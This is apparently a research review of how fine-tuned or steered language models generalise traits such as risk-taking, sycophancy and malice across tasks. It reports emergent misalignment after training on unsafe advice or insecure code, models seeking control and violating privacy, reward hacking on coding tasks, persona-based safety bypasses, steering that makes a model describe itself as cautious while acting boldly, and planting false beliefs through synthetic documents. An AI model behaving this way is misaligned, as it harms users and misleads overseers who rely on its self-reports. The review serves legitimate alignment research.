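The spread was also narrower than the term "emergent misalignment" suggests. Most of it was bad advice on one subject leading to bad advice on another. The team rated 25.4% of 547,156 of the medical and DIY answers as unsafe by their own criteria, but only 4.3% as misaligned by the original experiment's criteria. The straight lines appeared under both sets.

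A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and which layers the team trained made a clear difference. For the unsafe persona, training only the last three layers produced a flatter line than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. A flatter line doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept may also differ, so the team compared models with nearly equal rates in the trained subject. Training the late layers produced less spread, by a median of only 2 percentage points over all 1,450 comparisons, but by 28 points where at least half the answers in the trained subject were unsafe.

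The same change made almost no difference to sycophancy, which was about as common in a new subject as in the trained one. This may be due to the form of the questions. In the team's examples from both law and medicine, a user gives a first name and states a false belief. A model that had learned to agree with any message of this form would be sycophantic about every subject, even if it had no concept of a sycophant.

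### Training towards "thinking" or "feeling"

Giving dangerous advice and agreeing with false beliefs are both faults, so these experiments can't show whether neutral traits spread in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained four small models towards "thinking" or "feeling" and tested them on a benchmark they call SPACE, which covers a much wider range of tasks than the film recommendations described earlier. Each of the 12,159 training pairs contained a thinking-style and a feeling-style answer to the same instruction. The thinking model learned to prefer the first and the feeling model the second. Since both models saw the same text, a difference between them can't come from fine-tuning in general.

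In one task, the model interpreted indirect replies. If somebody asks "Are you coming tonight?" and hears "I have an early start tomorrow", the reply probably means no, but a cautious reader might call it unclear. Other tasks offered a choice between two gambles, or between a gambling machine with one known result and another with three. In a bargaining task, the model received offers from a buyer and could walk away. The table shows the rate for the feeling model minus the rate for the thinking model, in percentage points.

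| Model | Calls the reply unclear | Takes the riskier gamble | Picks the less-tried machine | Walks away from the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +69.7 | +19.0 | −52.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +57.6 | +22.6 | −34.5 | +26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +5.3 | +7.7 | −17.5 | +18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.5 | −0.9 | −6.9 | 0.0 |

The training clearly affected tasks unlike the training data, though much more in the Llama models than in the larger Qwen model. However, the gambles and machines are weaker evidence of a change in personality, because a growing preference for the option labelled B could explain the results for the machines, and also those for the gambles if B was usually the riskier one. The less-tried machine was machine A, and in all four models the feeling version also chose gamble B more often than the thinking version did (91% of the time compared with 38% in Llama 3.2 3B). The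 indirect replies and the bargaining don't have this problem, because the replies had no lettered options and the bargaining test varied the order of the choices.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the models. On tests of science, reading and arithmetic, 22 of the 24 changes in accuracy were smaller than 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was a fall of 2.25 points. But the arithmetic result depends on the scoring. When an answer counted as correct if any number in it was right, both versions of Llama 3.2 3B scored about 78%. In a later comparison that counted only the final number, the thinking version scored 35% and the feeling version 13%. The two versions may have differed more in how they ended their answers than in how well they calculated, but a change in how a model ends its answers could also affect other tasks.

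### Can a prompt undo the training?

The team then gave each trained model a prompt asking for the opposite preference. They counted the effect of training as "retained" in 102 of 138 comparisons (74%), meaning that behaviour still shifted in the same direction relative to the untrained model. But in about 25 of those 102, the training, or the training and prompt together, had changed nothing. Excluding these cases lowers the share to roughly two-thirds, compared with the half expected by chance.

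Comparing the trained and untrained models under the same prompt is more informative. The untrained Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tried machine 74.3% of the time and the feeling version 31.3%, a difference of 43 points. When both were prompted for thinking, the difference was 12.3 points, so part of the training effect remained. For the gambles, the difference shrank from 15 points to less than 2.

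This model's questionnaire answers followed the prompt almost completely. Training towards feeling had raised the share of feeling answers from 63.0% to 82.6%. With the thinking prompt, the share fell to 10.9%, compared with 8.7% for the untrained model, a difference of one item out of 46. If a single internal state controlled both questionnaire answers and choices, the prompt should have weakened the effects of training on both similarly. The machine task therefore counts somewhat against a shared disposition, although the gambles don't. The prompt may also have affected the questionnaire more because the questionnaire items were much closer to its wording.

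One weakness of SPACE is that it uses the Myers-Briggs categories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *BIG5-CHAT* that the Big Five has better support for its reliability and validity. SPACE also had no human results on how a "feeling" person would be expected to gamble or bargain. Its experiment can therefore show that training on one kind of behaviour affects others, but not whether those effects match the way traits and behaviour are related in people.

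### From everyday writing to questionnaires

Li and colleagues built their Big Five training data from 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose scores on the traits were known. For each trait, they trained a small Llama model to write like people who score high or low on it. They then used these models to steer another model's word choices as it wrote replies in 10,000 social situations. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, in which the same remark receives a reply from someone high in a trait and from someone low in it.

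The researchers trained two Llama 3 models on the dialogues and gave them the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a personality questionnaire. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model averaged 5.0 out of 5 with personas high in a trait and 1.3 with personas low in it. But the prompt still named the trait and its level, and without the training the model averaged 5.0 and 1.6 with a prompt alone. The results therefore don't show that the dialogues taught the model how to answer a questionnaire.

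They also gave the larger model tests of maths, common sense and other kinds of reasoning. For each trait, the table shows the average score with a persona high in that trait minus the average score with a persona low in it, in percentage points.

| Trait | Prompt alone | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.3 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +6.0 | +4.0 | +10.9 |
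| Extraversion | +1.2 | −1.1 | −12.7 |
| Agreeableness | +3.1 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −12.7 | −2.5 | −20.6 |

Only conscientiousness and neuroticism had a clear effect in the same direction under all three methods. Li and colleagues point out that conscientious people also tend to do better on such tasks and neurotic people worse. But the effect of neuroticism was sometimes very large. With a prompt alone and no training on the dialogues, the model answered 61.8% of the maths questions correctly as a calm person and 29.1% as a neurotic one. Since traits predict most human behaviour only weakly, this looks more like a caricature of a nervous person than a simulation of one. The model must already have had this caricature, because the prompt alone produced it.

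In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to train whole personalities into five models. They used 2,467 personal essays, which averaged about 770 words and were labelled high or low for each of the five traits. The writers hadn't tried to describe their personalities. One, for example, looks forward to a football game and complains about a boring calculus class and a noisy neighbour.

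After training, the models' answers to the IPIP-NEO questionnaire varied roughly 15% to 33% less, but they rarely matched the intended personality. Five traits with two levels each give 32 possible profiles. No model got more than three completely right, while guessing would get one right on average. Gemma-7B got three right before any training and no more than two afterwards.

This is a strict test, because a single wrong trait makes the whole profile wrong. If a model gets each trait right with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole profile right with probability a⁵. Getting three of 32 profiles right would therefore take only about 62% accuracy per trait, so a model could have learned something about each trait and still do badly. The prompt template also named the intended level of every trait, which would have been enough for a stronger model. The poor results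 may therefore be due more to how these small or old models handle five instructions at once than to what they could learn from the essays.

### What carries the spread?

Training on one behaviour might spread to others because the model has a concept of a trait, such as recklessness, and uses it wherever it applies. The model might instead have a general sense of good and bad conduct, so that learning one fault makes it behave worse in general. Or it may treat the old and new tasks alike only because both involve giving practical advice.

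Similarity clearly plays a part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activations in overlapping ways for training and test prompts. A test prompt's activations before fine-tuning also helped predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards. But similarity can't explain why training on insecure code requested for teaching didn't cause misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiment. The model must also have responded to the intentions that the examples implied.

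A general sense of good and bad would explain why such different training data lead to similar results. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how much they contributed to misaligned behaviour. The same three locations were among the top five in every fine-tuned model. The Dark Triad experiment also mostly produced a general shift towards bad character, whichever trait the models had learned.

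However, a single dimension from good to bad can't be the whole explanation. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall score on their benchmark had different faults. They also describe earlier work in which training on insecure code led models to seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, training only the late layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy, which would be surprising if both spread through the same dimension.

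SPACE is the clearest case of spread that doesn't involve good or bad behaviour, since neither thinking nor feeling is a fault. Liu and colleagues also trained three of the models on the other Myers-Briggs categories, and those results weaken the case for a trait concept. Training towards introversion, intuition or "perceiving" also made all three models call more replies unclear than training towards the opposite category did. Llama 3.2 3B called 78.5% of replies unclear after training towards introversion and 5.6% after training towards extraversion, a larger difference than between feeling and thinking. Four supposedly separate traits therefore had the same effect on this task. A tentative style of answering, common to all four sets of training examples, would explain that more simply than four different trait concepts.

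## Do questionnaire answers and actions depend on the same internal representation?

When training changes both a model's questionnaire answers and its choices, it may have made one internal change that affects both, or two separate changes. The outputs look the same either way. Steering vectors allow a more direct test because researchers can shift a model's internal state in one direction and see which outputs change.

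### A steering vector in two dimensions

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). To make a steering vector, researchers usually average the model's activations under each of two contrasting conditions, such as instructions to avoid risks and instructions to take them, and subtract one average from the other. The vectors built from stories about Alex were made the same way.

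For example, a model's state might be a list of only two numbers, which average (4, 3) under the risky instructions and (1, −1) under the cautious ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). If the model's state is (2, 1) just before it answers a question, a push of strength 2 adds twice this direction and moves the state to (3.2, 2.6). An equal push the other way moves it to (0.8, −0.6).

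A push's effect on the answer depends on how later layers use the two numbers. Suppose the rating of "I take risks" and the number of cards turned over in a gambling game both depend on a shared disposition and rise with the sum of the two numbers. Then any push that raises the rating also raises the number of cards. Now suppose the rating depends only on the first number and the number of cards only on the second. A push along (1, 0) changes the rating but not the number of cards, while the push along (0.6, 0.8) still changes both. So a direction that changes both outputs doesn't prove that they share a disposition, but directions that reliably change only one are evidence against a shared disposition.

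Steering allows a cleaner comparison than a persona prompt because it makes the same change to the model's activations during a questionnaire and during a game. A persona description may affect the model differently in the two settings, even if the wording is identical. Researchers can also run the questionnaire and the game in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy from one to the other.

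### Nine ways to push a model towards risk

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) applied this method to risk-taking. The paper, from the same group as the study of stated intentions, steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

They measured behaviour with two games. One was the card game from their earlier work, in versions with different stakes and numbers of bad cards. In the other, the model states how many times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and the model loses the money if it pumps that far.

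The self-report measures were the BFI-44 and DOSPERT. The BFI-44 was scored for the profile that Nicholson and colleagues linked to risk-taking, which is high openness and extraversion and low scores on the other three Big Five traits. DOSPERT asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race.

The team built directions towards risk from four kinds of source:

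- *Task instructions* (two methods): commands such as "Take maximum risks", or statements of an intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy in the game.
- *The model's own choices* (two methods): the team ranked versions of a game by how far the model would go in each, then contrasted its activations for the top and bottom of the ranking. These methods used no description of risk at all.
- *Descriptions of risk-takers* (three methods): for example, somebody who skydives without hesitation, or who seeks thrills.
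- *Big Five profiles* (two methods): descriptions of the risk-taking profile that never mention risk.

They pushed the model forwards and backwards along each direction and recorded the difference in its score. Since almost any disturbance changes a model's output a little, they did the same with eight random directions and used the standard deviation of those results as their unit. An effect counted only if it moved the score the intended way by more than 3.5 units. The table shows the median effects in these units. A case is one method tried on one model and one game.

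| Source of the direction | Cases where behaviour moved | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from the two kinds of trait description changed self-reports in 31 of 40 cases and behaviour in none. Directions derived from the model's own choices did almost the reverse. This pattern held at up to eight times the standard strength, although a few trait directions then affected behaviour in particular models, but some of these made Qwen more cautious.

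The same descriptions changed behaviour more when used as prompts. In all 12 combinations of model and trait description tested, the prompt moved behaviour in the intended direction, though usually much less than it moved self-report. At the standard dose, steering was typically about an eleventh as strong as a prompt with the same text. Even at the highest dose, the thrill-seeking vector had only 7% of the corresponding prompt's effect on behaviour. The trait vectors therefore missed some of what the models could get from reading the descriptions. This matters for the association explanation, which concerns what a model can do with a trait description, not whether one vector can replace it.

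### Risk, or just large numbers?

Task instructions seemed to affect both self-report and behaviour, as we would expect if both depended on a shared disposition. But one of the instructions also told the model to turn over as many cards as possible, so the resulting direction might simply encode "give a large number".

To check, the team built twelve directions for surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One came from contrasting "Always choose a large number" with its opposite, in questions such as how many copies to print. They then removed from each steering vector v whatever it shared with a surface direction q of length 1:

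v − (v · q)q.

In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (0, 1) from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0). If the card count depends only on the vector's second number, the vector no longer affects the count.

After the removal, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour and about 65% of their effect on self-report. The remaining effect on behaviour was too small to distinguish from that of random directions at any dose. One of the surface directions, built from an instruction to turn over many cards, had changed play in the card game more than the command to take risks did.

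However, turning over more cards in this game means taking more risk, so removing everything related to quantity may also remove part of a real risk-taking strategy, as the team acknowledges. This makes it hard to interpret the 32% as the share that was about risk.

The directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but only 7% of it carried over from one game to the other. They may not represent an appetite for risk either. A sensible player turns over more cards when few are bad and the rewards are high, so a direction derived from comparing boards could represent how favourable the board is. Pushing the model along that direction would make it turn over more cards without making it more willing to take risks, and would have little effect in the balloon game. None of the twelve surface directions controls for this.

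Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found more carry-over in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma 2 9B choose repeatedly between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. They used 3,000 choices to estimate the model's preference for each gamble, then used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted these preferences. Steering the model along this direction changed its choices between new gambles. A direction built by contrasting words for risk with words for safety had little effect on its choices, as did the trait descriptions in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment.

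Zhu and colleagues report that their method also changed how risky the model judged real-life events to be, and the text it wrote about risk. But they chose the best layer separately for each test. For the direction estimated from repeated choices, the best layer was 39 for gambles and 8 for event ratings, so the two tests did not use the same intervention. Judging an event to be risky also differs from being unwilling to take part in it. The result makes it less likely that directions estimated from choices always affect only one task, but it doesn't show that one direction controls both choices and self-report.

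### What "near-orthogonal" means

Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't move you along the other. For directions a and b of length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + aₙbₙ,

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 at right angles. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions that moved self-report were nearly orthogonal to those that moved behaviour.

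That alone is weak evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average size of about √(2/πn), or 0.012 when n is 4,096. Directions affecting the same output were much better aligned, with cosines 0.41 larger on average, which is more informative. The pattern appeared in all four models, although the permutation test had too few directions to give a p-value below 0.048.

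Small overlaps can also have large effects. Removing 5% of a task-instruction vector's length reduced its effect on behaviour by 59%, so the team tested the overlap between self-report and behaviour directly. After they removed everything the behaviour vectors shared with the directions built from trait descriptions, the behaviour vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect. Removing the own-choice directions reduced the effect of task instructions on self-reports just as little.

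In a stricter test, the team erased the own-choice directions from the model's activations at every layer while it answered, rather than editing the steering vector. The task-instruction vectors then kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. Self-report and behaviour may therefore depend on some of the same later processing, even though different directions trigger them. That processing could be related to risk, or it could just be how the model settles on a number. The team has evidence that the second explains most of the similar losses on questionnaires, because erasing the twelve surface directions stopped every kind of steering from working on self-report, while erasing twelve random directions had almost no effect. They don't extend this explanation to the drop to 29%.

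### Setting words against actions

The team then combined a direction B that moved behaviour with a direction S that moved self-report:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS, rescaled to length 1.

With B = (0, 1), S = (1, 0) and β = 0.4, the plus sign gives roughly (0.55, 0.83), which raises both the rating and the number of cards. The minus sign gives roughly (−0.55, 0.83), which lowers the rating but still raises the number of cards.

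Self-report and behaviour could not move in opposite directions, as they do in the second result, if B and S were the same direction. The combination with the minus sign would then reduce to (1 − 2β)B, which would raise both when β was below 0.5 and lower both when it was above.

With the plus sign, self-report and behaviour moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% to 89% across the four models. It was about as easy to make a model report more risk than it took as to make it report less. Underreporting risk is more worrying for anyone who uses questionnaires to check a model's safety, because the model would describe itself as cautious while acting boldly.

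These figures exclude cases where the self-report direction did not change the questionnaire answers. Including them lowers the 77% to about 70%.

Self-report and behaviour were still somewhat connected. Where the behaviour direction also shifted self-report slightly the same way, it was harder to move the two in opposite directions. This was hardest in Ministral, which reached the intended combination 29 percentage points less often with the minus sign than with the plus sign. Qwen showed no difference. Two mostly separate mechanisms with a weak link between them would explain this better than either a single disposition or two fully independent ones.

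### When one direction changes many answers

Other researchers have found directions with much broader effects. The best known are persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Another model uses the description to write contrasting system prompts and a set of questions. The model under study then answers the questions both in and out of character, which gives the two conditions to contrast.

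Researchers can use the vector to monitor whether a model's character is changing, as well as to steer the model. Chen and colleagues focused on a few undesirable traits, including evil and sycophancy. Later work built ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder instead of starting from a description. This tool breaks activations into a very large number of features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. The team compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, picked the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each of them.

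One feature that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, in speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers to 44 varied prompts, including requests for quick ways to make money and questions about ruling the world. Subtracting the direction from badly behaved models made them behave better.

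However, the feature didn't control every kind of bad behaviour. It led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that reactivating some features that had weakened during training also repaired misaligned models. Yet many of these features, when suppressed in the original model, did little to make it misbehave. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with 400 candidate features for each subject of training, 200 that had strengthened and 200 that had weakened. Even a trait as broad as malice therefore seems to involve many features, a few of them unusually powerful.

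Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis comes closer to linking self-report and behaviour. They built vectors for 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, in models with 27 to 70 billion weights, and obtained the axis by subtracting the average role vector from the default Assistant's. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to claim to be somebody else when asked questions such as "Who are you?", and also changed how often it gave in to prompts that use a persona to get around its safety training. But the axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual role, not personality traits such as anxiety or boldness.

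### A larger model and the Big Five

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that correspond to the Big Five personality traits. They had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire on these traits as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They then gave it each character's explanations as a description, asked it ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' questionnaire scores.

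The directions for the five traits were nearly orthogonal. They also separated adjectives that indicate a high level of a trait from those that indicate a low level, so the model had represented something more general than the questionnaire's items.

The directions were less useful for controlling the model. Steering along the extraversion direction moved the model from introverted choices to extraverted ones when it had to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best. But steering had no visible effect when the prompt described an extraverted character. It also made little difference to open-ended answers, although the researchers judged those only by reading them.

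The trait descriptions in Kocielnik and colleagues' study similarly changed self-reports and little else. But Frising and Balcells didn't measure any choices comparable to the two games. A direction may also predict a trait well without influencing how the model acts.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement could come from what the researchers measured. Wang and colleagues had another model judge whole written answers to prompts chosen because they might bring out bad behaviour. A push that changes tone and subject can affect such answers in many ways, whereas the card game's result depends only on the probabilities of a few numbers. The balloon game was even harder to measure, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on a valid answer, and the team had to ignore the rest. However, the use of open-ended text can't fully explain the disagreement, because Frising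 and Balcells' directions had the least effect on that kind of text.

The breadth of the trait matters too. A malicious character would answer questions about money, health and politics differently from the usual Assistant, but appetite for risk depends more on the situation, even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's behaviour in one risk game agreed only weakly with their behaviour in others. Big Five traits also predict little of what people do in such games, so a model that represents people accurately should barely change its play when pushed towards a Big Five profile. That wouldn't explain a similarly small change from the directions built from descriptions of outright gamblers and thrill-seekers.

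The models in the risk study were also smaller than GPT-4o and the models that Lu and colleagues steered. But Frising and Balcells' directions didn't have broad effects even in a 70-billion-parameter model. None of these studies ran the same test on small and large models, so the effect of size is unknown.

The way researchers find a direction probably makes the biggest difference. Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that changed the target behaviour most. Kocielnik and colleagues built most of their directions from a description and tested whatever directions resulted. Searching through many candidates is far more likely to find a direction that works, if one exists, but finding one doesn't show that a persona prompt normally activates it.

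Kocielnik and colleagues included a simplified persona vector for risk. They used one reply to each question where the original method uses ten, and didn't remove replies in which the model hadn't adopted the persona. Some of OLMo's replies began with a statement that an AI has no personal experiences. Several questions were about planning and deadlines, because the team had written them for the Big Five. The resulting vector raised self-reported conscientiousness along with every other trait, although the risk-loving replies used to build it hadn't sounded at all conscientious. It's therefore a poor guide to what the full method would do for risk.

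The tokens at which researchers steer the model may also matter. Frising and Balcells steered only at the last token of the prompt, while the other teams steered at every token. Steering at a single token may be too little to influence a long reply.

### What a missing direction doesn't prove

Averaging activations can miss a trait that a model represents. Suppose a bold character puts the two-number model in state (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and a cautious one puts it in (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. The two characters are distinguishable because the signs match only for the bold one. But both averages are (0, 0), so subtracting them gives no steering vector. Real models do represent some concepts in ways that need several dimensions.

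One behaviour can also have several directions, so separate directions don't prove separate dispositions. Kocielnik and colleagues mention earlier work that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal directions, each of which made a model write code. In their own results, task instructions and the model's own choices gave largely separate directions, yet both directions changed how the model played the card game.

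A shared disposition could also exist earlier in the network. Reading a persona description might put the model into one state, which later layers turn into separate signals for ratings and for choices. The team steered layers from about a quarter to three-quarters of the way through most of the models, so the steering could have acted on these signals after they had separated. The direction for a given trait also changes with depth, and a typical vector had almost nothing in common with its counterpart eight layers away.

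The risk study is good evidence against the simplest form of the shared-disposition explanation, in which a single direction in the middle layers controls both self-report and risk-taking. It bears much less on the plain association explanation, because a model could store the fact that thrill-seekers gamble, and use it only when a description and a bet appear together in the prompt, without having any general representation of boldness.

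Training may connect questionnaire answers and actions more firmly than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues point to an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained only to make risky choices, and not on questionnaires, went on to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The models' choices and self-descriptions may depend on the same disposition, or the models may have learned to recognise their own habits and describe them accurately.

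## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

The explanations make different predictions about the following experiments.

| Experiment | Item-mapping | Association | Shared disposition | Context | Task form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment survey and simulation with matched prompts | No trait effect on new questions in either format | Similar effects in both | Similar effects, which rise and fall with self-report | Effects shrink without the cues | Gap closes with equal measurements; neutral options shrink the effects |
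| Invented trait, taught through actions | No effect on new actions or items | New actions shift; items may too | Both shift together | No shift unless the prompt defines the word | Same result as in a control model |
| Invented trait, taught through questionnaire answers | Only the taught items shift | New items and actions shift | Both shift together | No shift unless the prompt defines the word | Same result as in a control model |
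| Known trait, with its usual behaviour reversed in training text | No change in behaviour | Trait effect weakens or reverses, even in new tasks | Self-report changes too | No change if the prompt stays the same | No change |
| Pretraining without inventories | Self-report no longer fits the trait | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Pretraining without text linking traits to actions | Little change | Behaviour no longer fits the trait | Neither fits the trait | Behaviour still fits if the prompt describes it | Little change |
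| Removing the internal effect of survey training | No change in behaviour to undo | Behaviour may stay changed | Self-report and behaviour both return to normal | No change in behaviour without a revealing prompt | Training on unrelated answers has the same effect |

Each prediction assumes that only one explanation is true. A mixture would give intermediate results.

### A fairer comparison of survey and simulation

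Borman and colleagues' survey and simulation differed in several ways at once. A better experiment would use the same investments in both. In the survey, the persona would say how it would divide $1,000 between a safer and a riskier company. In the simulation, it would have an account and invest the money.

The researchers would also vary whether the prompt gives returns and risks, whether it tells the model to make every action fit the traits, and whether the persona makes one decision or ten differently worded ones. Combined with the two formats, this makes 16 versions. The researchers would add neutral text to make all the prompts the same length. They would run each decision in a new conversation, listing the companies in random order and without labels such as "eco-conscious".

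The score would be the change in the amount invested in the riskier company for each step in a trait, with a confidence interval. People would do the same tasks, so the researchers could divide the model's effect by the human one. A ratio of 1 would mean the effects were the same size, while a model that exaggerated the human effect fivefold would have a ratio of 5.

The number of cases needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

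n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]² + 3,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). The function artanh puts correlations on a scale where their random error hardly depends on their size. For r = 0.2,

n = (2.80 / 0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 194.

Detecting a correlation of 0.1, which is more typical of how people's traits relate to their choices, would require 783 cases. Lulla and colleagues paid each participant $15 in their study of the Dark Triad, and at that rate 783 people would cost about $11,700.

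The original study's 243 personas would be more than enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 if their answers were independent, but all the answers came from one set of weights. If GPT-4 had learned an unusual association between neuroticism and investing, it would affect the answers of every neurotic persona. Adding more personas would measure that association more precisely without showing whether other models have learned it.

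Suppose the true correlation varies between models with a standard deviation τ. If researchers test M models with n personas each, the standard error of the average correlation is roughly

√[(τ² + 1/(n − 3)) / M].

If the true correlation varies between models with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.15, an invented but plausible value, then testing one model with 243 personas estimates the average correlation with a standard error of 0.16. Even a million personas would not bring that error below 0.15. Detecting an average correlation of 0.2 with 80% power would take about eight models, and more if several came from the same developer or were trained on much the same text.

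The same problem arises when researchers train models. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared four training runs of one kind with five of another. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so an exact test that treats each run as one case can't give a p-value below 1/126 (about 0.008), however many questions each model answers.

If trait effects were close to zero in both formats without the instruction and the labels, that would count against the association explanation. The main confound is that a survey question with exact returns and risks is almost a simulation already, so if the gap between the formats closed, the result could be hard to interpret. Varying the cues separately from the format reduces this problem. The experiment would need only about 171,000 short requests for eight models. Nobody appears to have varied all four factors together, but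 earlier studies have covered parts of the design. For example, Newsham and Prince left out the instruction to follow the traits, and Kocielnik and colleagues compared single conversations with separate ones.

### Teaching a trait that doesn't exist

A language model's training data contains too much about neuroticism for anyone to tell where the model learned each thing about it. If researchers instead used a made-up word for a trait, they would control everything in the training data about that trait.

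Researchers might use a made-up trait name, "tolvic", and write thousands of documents in which tolvic people get to the airport early, leave a spare key with a neighbour and copy their files to a second disk. The documents would contain no questionnaire items or words such as "cautious". After training a model on them, the researchers would prompt it with only "Tolvic: High" or "Tolvic: Low". They would test it on actions that the documents never mention, such as choosing a bond or adding a spare week to a project schedule, and on new questionnaire items such as "I like to have a backup plan".

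A control model would be trained on the same documents, but with "tolvic" attached to people at random, so that the word would appear equally often but the model could learn nothing consistent about it. Suppose the model trained on the original documents chose the bond 62% of the time for high tolvic and 45% for low, a difference of 17 percentage points, while the control model chose it 52% and 50% of the time, a difference of 2. The effect of the documents would then be 17 − 2 = 15 percentage points.

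In the reverse experiment, the researchers would train other models on documents that contain only tolvic people's answers to questionnaire items, then test what the personas do. This is the cleanest test of item-mapping, because the models would learn the trait's scoring key and nothing else about it.

In their study of simulated respondents, Milano and Marocco never trained their models on the 20 new items, but they used those items to choose which saved version of each model to keep. As a precaution, the tolvic experiment should have a further set of items and actions that the researchers don't look at until the end.

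### Can models act on what they have only read?

The experiment depends on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that don't appear in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with seven fictitious chatbots. The training data stated, for example, that a chatbot called Pangolin replies in German, but included no examples of it doing so. The researchers then asked GPT-3 to answer as Pangolin.

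When the training data repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the model behaved correctly in at most 6% of cases. An untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Accuracy rose to 17% when the data instead contained 300 paraphrases of each description. When the prompt identified the chatbot only by the company behind it, the model had to combine facts from two documents, and the best result was 9%.

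Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them. A model can therefore describe a character correctly and still fail to play it, which is one way its self-reports can differ from its behaviour.

These were old models, but a later one also had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed it examples of one chatbot's behaviour and asked GPT-4o for its own name. It could identify the chatbot that spoke German. But after seeing answers made up mostly of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to name the chatbot described as answering that way. The tolvic experiment should include a similar test, in which the model reads about several actions and judges whether the person is tolvic.

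Researchers now usually plant facts by synthetic-document fine-tuning. They write a short account of an imaginary world, have a language model turn it into news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and train the target model to predict this text. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers listed 11 key facts and asked for 75 types of document per fact and 40 ideas per type, or 33,000 ideas in total. They generated one to ten documents from each idea, perhaps 180,000 in all.

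A smaller set of documents may be enough. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained each of 25 models on 10,000 documents about a single fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that documents work better when they are consistent with the imaginary world they describe and state its facts directly, while realism and credible sources matter much less.

Training documents can also connect previously unrelated traits. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations. In the simplest example, the first model's documents explained a taste for certain cheeses by a belief in affordable goods, and the second's explained it by pro-American values. Both models learned the same cheese preferences from fine-tuning, but the first came to favour affordability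 more generally, and the second came to favour America.

Jose and Stastny obtained a similar result. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 documents which said that models that cheat on their training tasks prefer to judge right and wrong by consequences, and then trained it to cheat on coding problems. The model became much more likely to justify its moral choices by their consequences. Training on the documents alone or on cheating alone did not have this effect. The coding problems did not involve ethics, so the link must have come from the documents.

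### How far do the lessons carry?

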